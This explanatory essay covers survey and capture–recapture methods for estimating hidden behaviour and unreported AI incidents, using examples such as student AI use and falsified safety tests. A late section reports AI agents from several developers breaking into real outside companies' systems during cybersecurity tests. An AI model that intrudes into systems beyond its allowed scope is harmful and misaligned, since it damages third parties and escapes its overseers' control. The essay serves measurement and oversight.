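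The true positive rate is the share of ties to group members that respondents report. It falls when acquaintances don't know about the conduct or know but keep quiet. The degree ratio is the average number of people group members know, divided by the average number that non-members know. In the last row of the table, the degree ratio is 200/300 and the true positive rate is 1/5, so the adjusted estimate is 20,000 / (2/3 × 1/5) = 150,000. The frame ratio matters when the survey covers only part of the population. For a survey of adults, it is the number of adults the average adult knows, divided by the number of adults the average person of any age knows.

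Clustering does not necessarily bias the estimates. If the survey can reach everyone, a random sample will on average include the right proportion of people who know many users, even if most people know none. But estimates will vary widely from sample to sample, because they depend on how many of these people each sample happens to include. The estimates will be biased if the survey misses these people altogether, or if users have fewer acquaintances than other people.

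Respondents may also wrongly report acquaintances as members of the group, a separate problem that earlier scale-up researchers seem to have overlooked, according to Feehan and Salganik. These mistakes inflate the estimate, and even a low error rate has a large effect when the group is rare. If each respondent in the invented survey wrongly took one acquaintance in 1,000 for a user of the banned tool, those mistakes would produce 300 of the 600 reports. Such mistakes seem likely with AI, since people often guess from polished writing that somebody has used a chatbot.

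### A second sample from the hidden group

The generalized estimator uses the number of reports that members of the hidden group actually receive. To measure that number, researchers need a second sample, drawn from the hidden group itself.

Members of a hidden population probably can't say how many people in the whole country would report them as members, so Feehan and Salganik suggest asking about groups of known size. An interviewer might ask a drug injector how many widowers they know, and then how many of those widowers know about the drug use. If the groups in the questions make up 2% of adults, and a typical user of a banned AI tool says that 1.2 people in those groups know about the use, then about 1.2/0.02, or 60, adults know.

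The chosen groups must be about as likely as everyone else to know about the hidden behaviour. Feehan and Salganik say that postal workers would probably be suitable for a study of drug injectors, but treatment counsellors would not, because they are more likely than most people to know who injects drugs. In a study of AI misuse at work, the equivalent mistake would be to ask about computer security staff.

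The researchers tested both estimators on simulated populations of 5,000. Each simulated survey interviewed 500 people from the sampling frame and 30 from the hidden group. In one scenario, the frame covered half the population, respondents reported half their ties to the hidden group, and the group's members had fewer ties to outsiders than they would under random mixing. The basic estimates averaged about 50, while the generalized estimates averaged about 150, the group's true size.

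The simulated members answered accurately, but real members may not. People tend to overestimate how much others know about them. An acquaintance who knows may also refuse to say so in a survey, for instance out of loyalty. Both problems make the measured number of reports per member too high and the estimated group size too low.

Finding the second sample is harder still. The usual method is respondent-driven sampling, which has the weaknesses that studies in Uganda and elsewhere revealed. Safety shortcuts add another difficulty, because only people who admit taking one can say how many colleagues know about it, and those who admit it to a researcher may also have been more open with colleagues. The sample would miss people who told nobody, so the correction for low visibility would be too small.

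It is easier to imagine a basic scale-up survey of AI laboratories, in which researchers ask a sample of staff how many colleagues they know to have recorded a safety test as passed without running it. Staff probably know about such things only within their own team, so the answers would need a large correction, and researchers would have no good source for estimating it. In a small team, a truthful answer of "one" could also point to a particular person.

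Basic estimates can still be close to the truth. Josephs and colleagues describe a 1994 telephone survey of 1,554 Americans that produced an estimate of 800,000 people with HIV, in line with official figures. Not all of a person's acquaintances would know their HIV status, so errors may have cancelled out. This is possible under Feehan and Salganik's formula, in which the basic estimate is right whenever the three factors multiply to 1. Without an official figure for comparison, a researcher studying AI misuse could not tell whether errors had cancelled out.

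### Teenagers who know a maker of sexual AI images

Figures in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) allow a rough version of this calculation. The organisation, which studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025, using opt-in panels and inviting them through their parents. It asked whether they or someone they knew had ever created nude or other sexual content with AI. 8% said they had, and 13% said they knew someone who had.

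The two percentages do not fit together easily. Let *p* be the share of teenagers who have made such images, *v* their visibility and *d* the number of other teenagers each one knows. If acquaintances are independent of one another, then:

share who know of a maker = 1 − (1 − *p* × *v*)ᵈ

If 8% is correct, each teenager knows 50 others, and makers hide nothing, the formula gives 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%, whereas the survey found 13%.

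Low visibility could explain the difference. The formula gives 13% only if *v* is about 3.5%, which means that fewer than two of a maker's 50 acquaintances knew.

Visibility could be somewhat higher with clustering, because the same few teenagers might each know of several makers, but this can explain only part of the gap. If 8% of teenagers make images and each teenager has 50 acquaintances, the average teenager is acquainted with four makers. If all makers were visible but only 13% of teenagers knew of any, those 13% would have to know of about 31 each, more than half of their acquaintances. If visibility were 10%, they would know of about three each, which is easier to believe in a school where a group of friends shares such pictures.

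The survey shows clustering. About half of the teenagers who said they had made such content also knew someone else who had, compared with roughly one in nine of the rest. Friends may learn from one another or tell one another about it, but careless respondents who tick "yes" to everything would produce the same pattern.

Finally, the 8% could be wrong. If acquaintances were independent and visibility were perfect, a true share of only 0.28% would be enough for 13% of teenagers to know a maker. But nearly all the admissions would then have to be false, which is hard to believe when most makers have good reason to hide what they did. If some makers denied it, the true share is above 8% and the 13% is even harder to explain. Very low visibility, with some clustering, therefore seems the most likely main explanation, but the survey cannot establish how much each contributes.

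Sharing images seems to be more visible than making them. In the same survey, 9% said they had shared sexual AI content and 22% said they knew someone who had. Under the same assumptions, this implies a visibility of about 5.5%.

Common Sense Media also cites a 2024 survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, in which one in ten people aged 9 to 17 knew someone who had used AI to make nude images of other children. Neither figure measures how many young people make such images. If one person became notorious for it in a school of 1,000 pupils, hundreds could truthfully say they knew someone who had done it.

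It would help to ask teenagers how many makers they know rather than whether they know one, how they found out, and how many people their own age they know altogether. Asking makers how many of their friends know about the images would give a direct, if imperfect, measure of visibility.

### When students describe their peers

Some researchers ask respondents for a general impression of other people instead of a count of acquaintances. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. AI use is not always misuse, but many teachers forbid it and students may be ashamed of it.

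The researchers think that students under-report their own use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true figure is probably close to 90%, but acknowledges that the team had no record of actual use to check it against. A University of Chicago article explains that the respondents belong to the same student body as their peers, so asking about their own use and asking about their peers' use should produce about the same number.

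If the 90% estimate is right and nobody falsely claims to use AI, then a third of users denied using it. That is nearly as high as the 37% of convicted people who hid their convictions in Preisendörfer and Wolter's study. This is possible, but it is a lot of concealment for something that some teachers encourage.

The team described the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Many thought that students hid their use because they were ashamed or afraid of punishment. This is evidence that AI use carries a stigma, but these students knew no more about their classmates' habits than the original respondents did. One of them, quoted in The Hechinger Report, offered the opposite explanation, that a small number of heavy users gives the impression that everybody is doing it.

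Students may well overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the Hechinger Report notes they often do with heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex. They can easily see a classmate using AI on a laptop in a lecture, but they don't notice when someone does an assignment without it.

Estimates based on what students report about their friends can be biased even if every report is accurate. Suppose 60% of students use AI and have 20 friends each, while the other 40% have 10 friends each, and friendships otherwise form at random. Users would then make up 12 of every 16 friends, or 75%, so accurate reports would overstate use on campus by 15 percentage points.

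The wording of the peer question may matter even more. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student can reasonably count as a user, so even respondents who knew the true rate might all say yes. On this reading, the 60% and the 90% measure different things, and the gap could appear even if respondents reported their own use honestly and judged their peers' use accurately.

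Questions about frequency avoid part of this problem. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that students' most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about other people was four to five days. The difference is large, but it is between a most common answer and a median.

Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont for *Generative AI in Higher Education*. On average, the students estimated that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. That was less than four points above the 61.6% who said they used it at least occasionally, meaning a few times a month.

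Even this result depends on what "regularly" means. About 37% of the Middlebury students used AI at least a few times a week. If respondents had that in mind, they overestimated their peers' use by 28 points. If they also counted less frequent users, including the 23.5% who used it only a few times a semester, the total was 82.5% and their guesses were 17 points too low. Comparing self-reports with peer reports requires the same definition in both questions.

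Rewarding accurate guesses did not remove the gap between guesses and self-reports in one German study. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked 236 university teachers and students how often the other group used AI for six academic tasks, such as writing and translation. Students earned a bonus if their average guess matched what teachers reported, and teachers earned a donation to charity if theirs matched what students reported. Both groups guessed higher than the other group reported. Because the reward depended on reported rather than actual use, participants who suspected under-reporting should have lowered their guesses. This makes overestimation a more likely explanation for the gap, though participants may not have reasoned this way. The study had no record of actual use, so teachers could still have been right about what students do.

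People do not always overestimate how many of their peers use AI, either. Before a teaching exercise described in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), 75% of students said they used generative AI for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers did. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), about 80% of high-school students believed that many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their teachers would not approve of. Only 25% said they had never done so themselves, so the students' view of their classmates may have been accurate.

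People can also overlook AI use. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans for their impressions of people who had sent messages. Participants who were told nothing about AI judged the senders almost exactly as favourably as those who were told that a person had written every word, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The study measured impressions rather than estimates of how common AI use is, but the result suggests that people rarely suspect AI use when they can't see it.

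A falsified safety test is probably hard for colleagues to notice. Those who see only the completed record have no reason to doubt it, so they may underestimate how common such shortcuts are. A scandal at one laboratory could have the opposite effect and make the practice seem common everywhere.

Under-reporting and overestimation have to be tested with different evidence. If students hide their own use, more should admit it when they are surer that nobody can trace their answers, and list experiments are designed to give them that assurance. Peer reports would be more informative if they were about particular people. Researchers could pick five classmates at random from a course list, ask whether each one had used AI for the last assignment, and ask how the respondent knew. Random selection would stop popular students from being counted several times, and asking how the respondent knew would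 separate observation from guesswork.

The strongest test is to compare answers with records of what each person actually did. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of how people change their answers to look good, focuses on studies with such records. It also warns that techniques meant to encourage honesty can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

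The Bayesian truth serum uses predictions about other people to encourage honest answers about oneself. Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2004. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and their own answer earns a score of:

logarithm of (actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

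The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents say "yes" to a question about skipping a test, and everyone predicted 20%. A "yes" scores log(30/20), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms, and a "no" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

Honest answers should score better because people treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. An engineer who has skipped a test will tend to give a higher estimate of how common skipping is than one who never has. Each therefore expects their own true answer, "yes" or "no", to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that telling the truth is the best strategy if everyone else does so, under assumptions that include a large sample and a shared starting belief about how common the behaviour might be.

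John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the method on research psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 (36%) responded. The anonymous survey asked about ten practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to inventing data. The researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, that they would donate to a charity the respondent chose, and that they would give more the more truthful the answers were according to the scoring rule. The other respondents answered without this incentive.

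| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had more effect on answers about practices that respondents considered harder to defend. This is what one would expect if it made people more honest, but the answers could not be checked because there was no record of what any psychologist had done. The falsification figures rest on a few dozen admissions at most, so a few careless answers could affect them.

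John and colleagues also asked respondents what share of other psychologists had used each practice, and what share of those would admit it. Dividing the observed admission rate by the share expected to admit it gives another estimate of prevalence. If 2% admit a practice and respondents think one in ten of those who used it would admit it, the estimate is 20%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the admission rate, the guessed prevalence and this calculated figure. For falsifying data, the result was about 9%, against an admission rate of 1.7%. Most of the difference therefore comes from psychologists' beliefs about their colleagues, which are as uncertain as the Chicago students' beliefs about their classmates.

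Such beliefs can also make the scoring rule reward dishonest answers. If 60% of students say they use AI and everyone predicted 90%, a "yes" scores log(60/90), which is negative, while a "no" scores log(40/10), which is positive. A student who uses AI and expects this result would score higher by denying it. The psychologists heard that honest answers would earn more and probably did not work through the formula, so the method may have relied mainly on their trust in that promise.

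Critics have concentrated on the survey's wording. Someone who "failed to report all of a study's dependent measures" may have hidden an awkward result or left out an irrelevant measure to save space. The survey also asked whether people had ever done these things, so a single lapse in a long career counted as much as a habit. In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) asked German psychologists more precise questions, along with how often they had used each practice, and estimated much lower prevalence.

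No published study appears to have repeated the truth-serum experiment with machine-learning researchers. The charity donation would suit this group, because it allows surveyors to reward individual respondents without learning their names. The questions would need to be worded with the care that Fiedler and Schwarz recommend. An engineer who dropped a broken test and one who concealed a failure could both truthfully answer yes to "Have you ever left a safety test out of a report?" A more useful question would ask how many times in a set period, such as the past 12 months, the respondent had left out a working test whose result counted against release.

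## Estimating incidents that nobody reported

Researchers can sometimes count incidents without questioning the people responsible, because incidents can leave records. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice, for example, may lead to a news story, a lawsuit or an internal report. Any one collection of these records will be incomplete, but comparing two collections can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both.

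### Where current counts come from

Most public counts of AI incidents are based on press reports. Volunteers send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and its editors sort them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gets its data from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the groups that describe harm from AI.

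*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", which could have led to harm but had not. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database held only 657 incidents in May 2024. Its growth could mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that volunteers submit more articles. Just 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions, so the count depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

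Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass before it enters such a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents reaching each filter passed it (an invented figure), only about 12% would pass all six.

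The researchers also searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among US users, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, they had three individual cases. Using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, they estimated that about 4 million conversations that year fitted the description. This estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. Most of those conversations probably led to no injury that a newspaper could report, but the estimate suggests that press counts reveal little about failures that happen in private.

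### Company disclosures and legal duties

Companies rarely report AI incidents in their regulatory filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. Companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the event or in its next regular filing. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to outsiders may cost investors nothing. The study covered only incidents that were already public, so it cannot show how many others the companies knew about.

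The laws that require developers to report incidents to governments are also narrow.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control |
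| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents |

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025). Violations can cost up to $1 million each. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), such incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A falsified safety test that hurt nobody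 would not fall into any of these categories.

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because an amendment postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to publish the reports. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

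### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture, the method behind the matching of coded identities, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from every list. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 120 incidents, list B has 90, and 30 appear on both. List A therefore contains a third of the incidents on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should contain about a third of those too, which makes 360 in total:

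total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) / incidents on both = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360

Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents. The other 180, half of the total, are on neither list.

If the two lists have *a* and *b* entries, and *m* entries appear on both, the usual approximate standard error is the square root of *ab*(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*)/*m*³. Here it is about 46, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 270 to 450. This interval covers only chance variation, and the error from wrong assumptions can be much larger.

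### When the lists overlap too much or too little

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists compiled from news reports break this assumption, because incidents that make international news tend to appear on both, while those covered only by a local paper may appear on neither. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many sources.

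In this invented example, there are really 400 incidents:

| Press coverage | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Little | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 90 | 57 |

The formula gives 120 × 90 / 57, or 189, less than half the true number. Applying it to each row separately gives 100 and 300, both correct. Dividing incidents by country, language or type of harm can therefore reduce the error, if the divisions reflect what makes an incident newsworthy. But estimates from smaller groups are unstable. If the second row had two shared incidents instead of three, its estimate would rise from 300 to 450.

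Mismatched definitions have the opposite effect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD monitor classifies events that could have caused harm as hazards, separate from incidents. AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), covers only events that become public, so it excludes any incident that a company successfully hides.

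If 30 of the 90 entries on list B are hazards, which list A excludes, then only 60 entries are comparable and the correct estimate is 120 × 60 / 30, or 240. Including the hazards would raise the estimate to 360.

Failing to recognise the same incident on both lists also inflates the estimated total. If researchers miss ten of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 360 to 540. Dates are unreliable for matching incidents because databases typically record when a report appeared, which can be days or months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can become a separate entry.

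Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to compare records when they merged the three databases, and they told it to keep doubtful cases separate. This is sensible for a catalogue, where wrongly merging two records erases an incident. In a capture–recapture study, the same caution would raise the estimate.

### What a third list adds

A third list can reveal whether the first two overlap more than they would by chance. Suppose researchers add list C, compiled from insurance claims:

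| | On A and B | On A only | On B only | On neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not on list C | 30 | 60 | 30 | unknown |

Lists A and B still have 120 and 90 incidents, and they now share 50, so the two-list formula gives 216. But the first row shows that the lists are not independent. If they were, the product of the outer two numbers divided by the product of the inner two would be about 1, but it is (20 × 20) / (10 × 10), or 4.

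If A and B are linked just as strongly among incidents missing from list C, the unknown number is 4 × 60 × 30 / 30, or 240. Adding the 180 incidents on at least one list gives a total of 420, almost twice the two-list estimate.

Three lists are not enough to test whether the link is equally strong in both rows. The estimated total is also sensitive to small counts, and would fall to 355 if 15 incidents were on all three lists instead of 20. The third list should come from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator, because another press-based list would miss the same kinds of incidents as the first two.

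Even with ten lists, the estimate would leave out incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them. If the invented world contained another 1,000 incidents that nobody had noticed or recorded, the estimate would still be 420.

No published study appears to have used capture–recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies the method to migrant deaths, using several overlapping reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. The model divides incidents into groups and also estimates the number of deaths in the unrecorded incidents. An AI version could estimate the harm done as well as the number of incidents.

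In the merged databases, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and another 6,129 that only the OECD monitor had. If the monitor had also included half of the 2,872, the two-list formula would give a total of about 15,100. If it had included 80%, the total would be about 10,500. Either total would probably be too low for the incidents that newspapers could have covered, because the databases rely on the same press, although duplicates and hazards would push it up. Neither total would cover incidents that stayed inside a laboratory.

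Official reports would make a better second list, but researchers have to match individual incidents, which they can't do with anonymised totals. A regulator could do the matching itself and publish only how many incidents appear on both lists.

### Checking a register against a fuller search

Researchers can search a sample of cases thoroughly and check how many of the incidents they find are in the official register, instead of looking for a second existing list. The best-measured example comes from hospitals.

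The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published its newest comparison, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in 2025. Reviewers had already identified 299 events in which care harmed patients, among 770 people who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and they answered for 266. Advisory Board (2025) reports that the hospitals had missed 49% of these, and that it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. They had definitely recorded the remaining 94 events, or 35%.

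Most of the reasons hospitals gave for missing patient harm events concerned judgement. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff had regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and 16% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Hospitals had an interest in giving innocent explanations, but the pattern suggests that people can fail to report about half of harm events without trying to hide them.

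HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to the federal Medicare agency or a state, but reported only five of them. They voluntarily reported another seven, so outside bodies received reports of about 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%.

An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable. Hospitals may have improved since then, but the newer study also counted events captured by other monitoring systems, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

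The estimated total depends heavily on which of these rates one borrows. If an AI laboratory's register held 40 incidents, a 35% capture rate would imply a total of about 114, and a 14% rate would imply about 286.

A laboratory could measure its own reporting rate with a confidential survey. Suppose the register has 40 entries, and staff describe 50 different incidents in the survey, ten of which are in the register. The register therefore contains an estimated 20% of all incidents, which implies a total of 200. This is the capture–recapture formula again, 40 × 50 / 10, with the survey as the second list. The estimate will be too low if widely witnessed incidents are more likely to appear both in the register and in the survey, or if staff who are afraid to file a report also keep quiet in the survey.

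To match incidents, researchers need details such as the date and the system involved, and these could identify the respondent. Asking respondents whether anyone reported the incident is safer, though they will not always know. The US government's crime survey asks a similar question about reports to the police.

AI research has not produced such an estimate. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, surveyed 86 people who build software with existing AI models and compared the failures they worried about with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. This comparison does not show how many incidents went unreported.

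### Aviation's confidential reports

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known attempt to make people willing to report. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash in December 1974, when a misunderstood clearance led an airliner to descend into a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

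The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations, pays for it, but NASA receives the reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and staff combine reports about the same event. They may call the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, send back the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

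Reporters also gain some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

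A copy of this system for AI would probably attract reports of mistakes and near misses, but fewer reports of safety shortcuts. An engineer who knowingly recorded a test as passed without running it would not be protected, because the first condition excludes deliberate acts.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at the beginning and now generally receives more than 10,000, but flying has clearly not become 25 times more dangerous. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260. Pilots may make more mistakes than mechanics, but they may also outnumber them, know the reporting system better, or have more to gain from immunity.

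Calculating an incident rate requires a complete count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. The reporting system provides neither, so the FAA says the reports should generally not be used to determine trends or how incidents are distributed, though it considers them effective for identifying hazards. Searches of the public database are even less suitable for counting incidents because, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter it.

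NASA also surveyed pilots directly, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) reviewed the survey. Pilots reported how many hours they had flown and how often various events had happened to them, which in principle gives a rate. The review found implausibly high answers for many types of event, and a disproportionate number of answers ending in 0 or 5. Either the pilots had answered wrongly or someone had entered the data wrongly. A survey that asks AI staff for counts would need to check extreme answers while the respondent is still there.

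### Incidents that staff did not notice

All these methods depend on somebody noticing the incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the agents but decided they did not need to stop the test.

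Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). An OpenAI technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to the attack on 20 July. Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first account.

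A survey of OpenAI's staff in early July would therefore have missed the problem even if everyone had answered honestly. Most employees would have known nothing about it, and those who had seen the alert had judged that the test could continue, much as hospital staff classed harm as a normal complication. The victim was better placed than the developer to report the break-in.

Axios reports that the agents also entered the systems of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and an account at another service. A database could list the whole episode as one incident or as three break-ins, so a capture–recapture study would have to apply the same counting rule to every list.

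Other developers disclosed similar events soon afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. British government testers reported a separate case. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports Meta's confirmation that one of its models had entered another company's systems. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reports a similar admission from Google.

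These three companies' disclosure dates do not show when anyone first noticed the incidents. Several disclosures within a few weeks could mean that such incidents had become more common, or that OpenAI's case had prompted other developers to look harder. To tell which, investigators would need to search the records of older tests as carefully as those of recent ones.

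## Using chance to hide individual answers

An engineer who records a safety test as passed without running it may leave no trace and have no witnesses, in which case researchers can only ask the engineer. Randomized response is a question format for such cases. It uses a chance device, such as a coin or a die, to hide what any single answer means. Researchers can't tell which respondents broke the rule, but they can estimate how many did.

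### Warner's spinner

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed the first version. People who have done the sensitive thing belong to group A, and everyone else to group B. The interviewer hands the respondent a spinner that points to A with a known probability and otherwise to B. The respondent spins it where the interviewer can't see, then says "yes" if it points to their own group and "no" if not. A "yes" can therefore come from an engineer who skipped a test and got A, or from one who didn't skip it and got B.

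The calculation uses three quantities:

- π is the true prevalence, the share of people who belong to group A;
- *p* is the probability that the spinner points to A (not prevalence, as in earlier formulas);
- λ is the share of respondents who say "yes".

Members of group A say "yes" with probability *p* and members of group B with probability 1 − *p*, so:

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*) = π(2*p* − 1) + 1 − *p*

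Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.75 and 300 of 1,000 engineers say "yes". The estimated share who skipped a test is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 10%. If that is correct, about 75 of the 300 who said "yes" skipped a test and the other 225 did not.

The protection is only partial. In this example, 25% of the people who said "yes" had skipped a test, compared with 10% of all respondents. Moving *p* closer to one half protects respondents more, but the researcher learns less from each answer. When *p* is one half, people who have skipped a test and people who haven't say "yes" equally often, so the survey provides no information. When *p* is 1, the spinner always points to A, which is the same as asking the question directly.

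### How many respondents it takes

The spinner adds noise, which makes the estimate less precise. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, write the variance for *n* respondents as the sum of two parts:

variance = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²]

The first part is the usual sampling variance, and the second comes from the spinner. With 1,000 respondents, a true rate of 10% and *p* = 0.75, the two parts are 0.00009 and 0.00075. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 2.9 percentage points. If everyone answered honestly, a direct question would have a standard error of 0.9 points and would need about 107 respondents to match the randomized version's precision.

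With 150 respondents, the standard error rises to 7.5 points. A 95% interval around an estimate of 10% would run from about −5% to 25%, and roughly one survey in 11 would produce a negative estimate. Even if the 150 respondents were a laboratory's entire safety staff, which would eliminate sampling error, the spinner alone would leave a standard error of 7.1 points. Researchers would need a gap of about 21 points to show that two laboratories of this size differed.

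Whether the randomized question is more accurate than a direct one depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In one of his examples, 60% of people belong to the sensitive group, 10% of them would deny it when asked directly, and the sample is 1,000. The randomized question's mean squared error is 1.62 times that of the direct question when *p* = 0.6, but only 0.40 times when *p* = 0.7. These comparisons assume that everyone answers honestly when the spinner is used.

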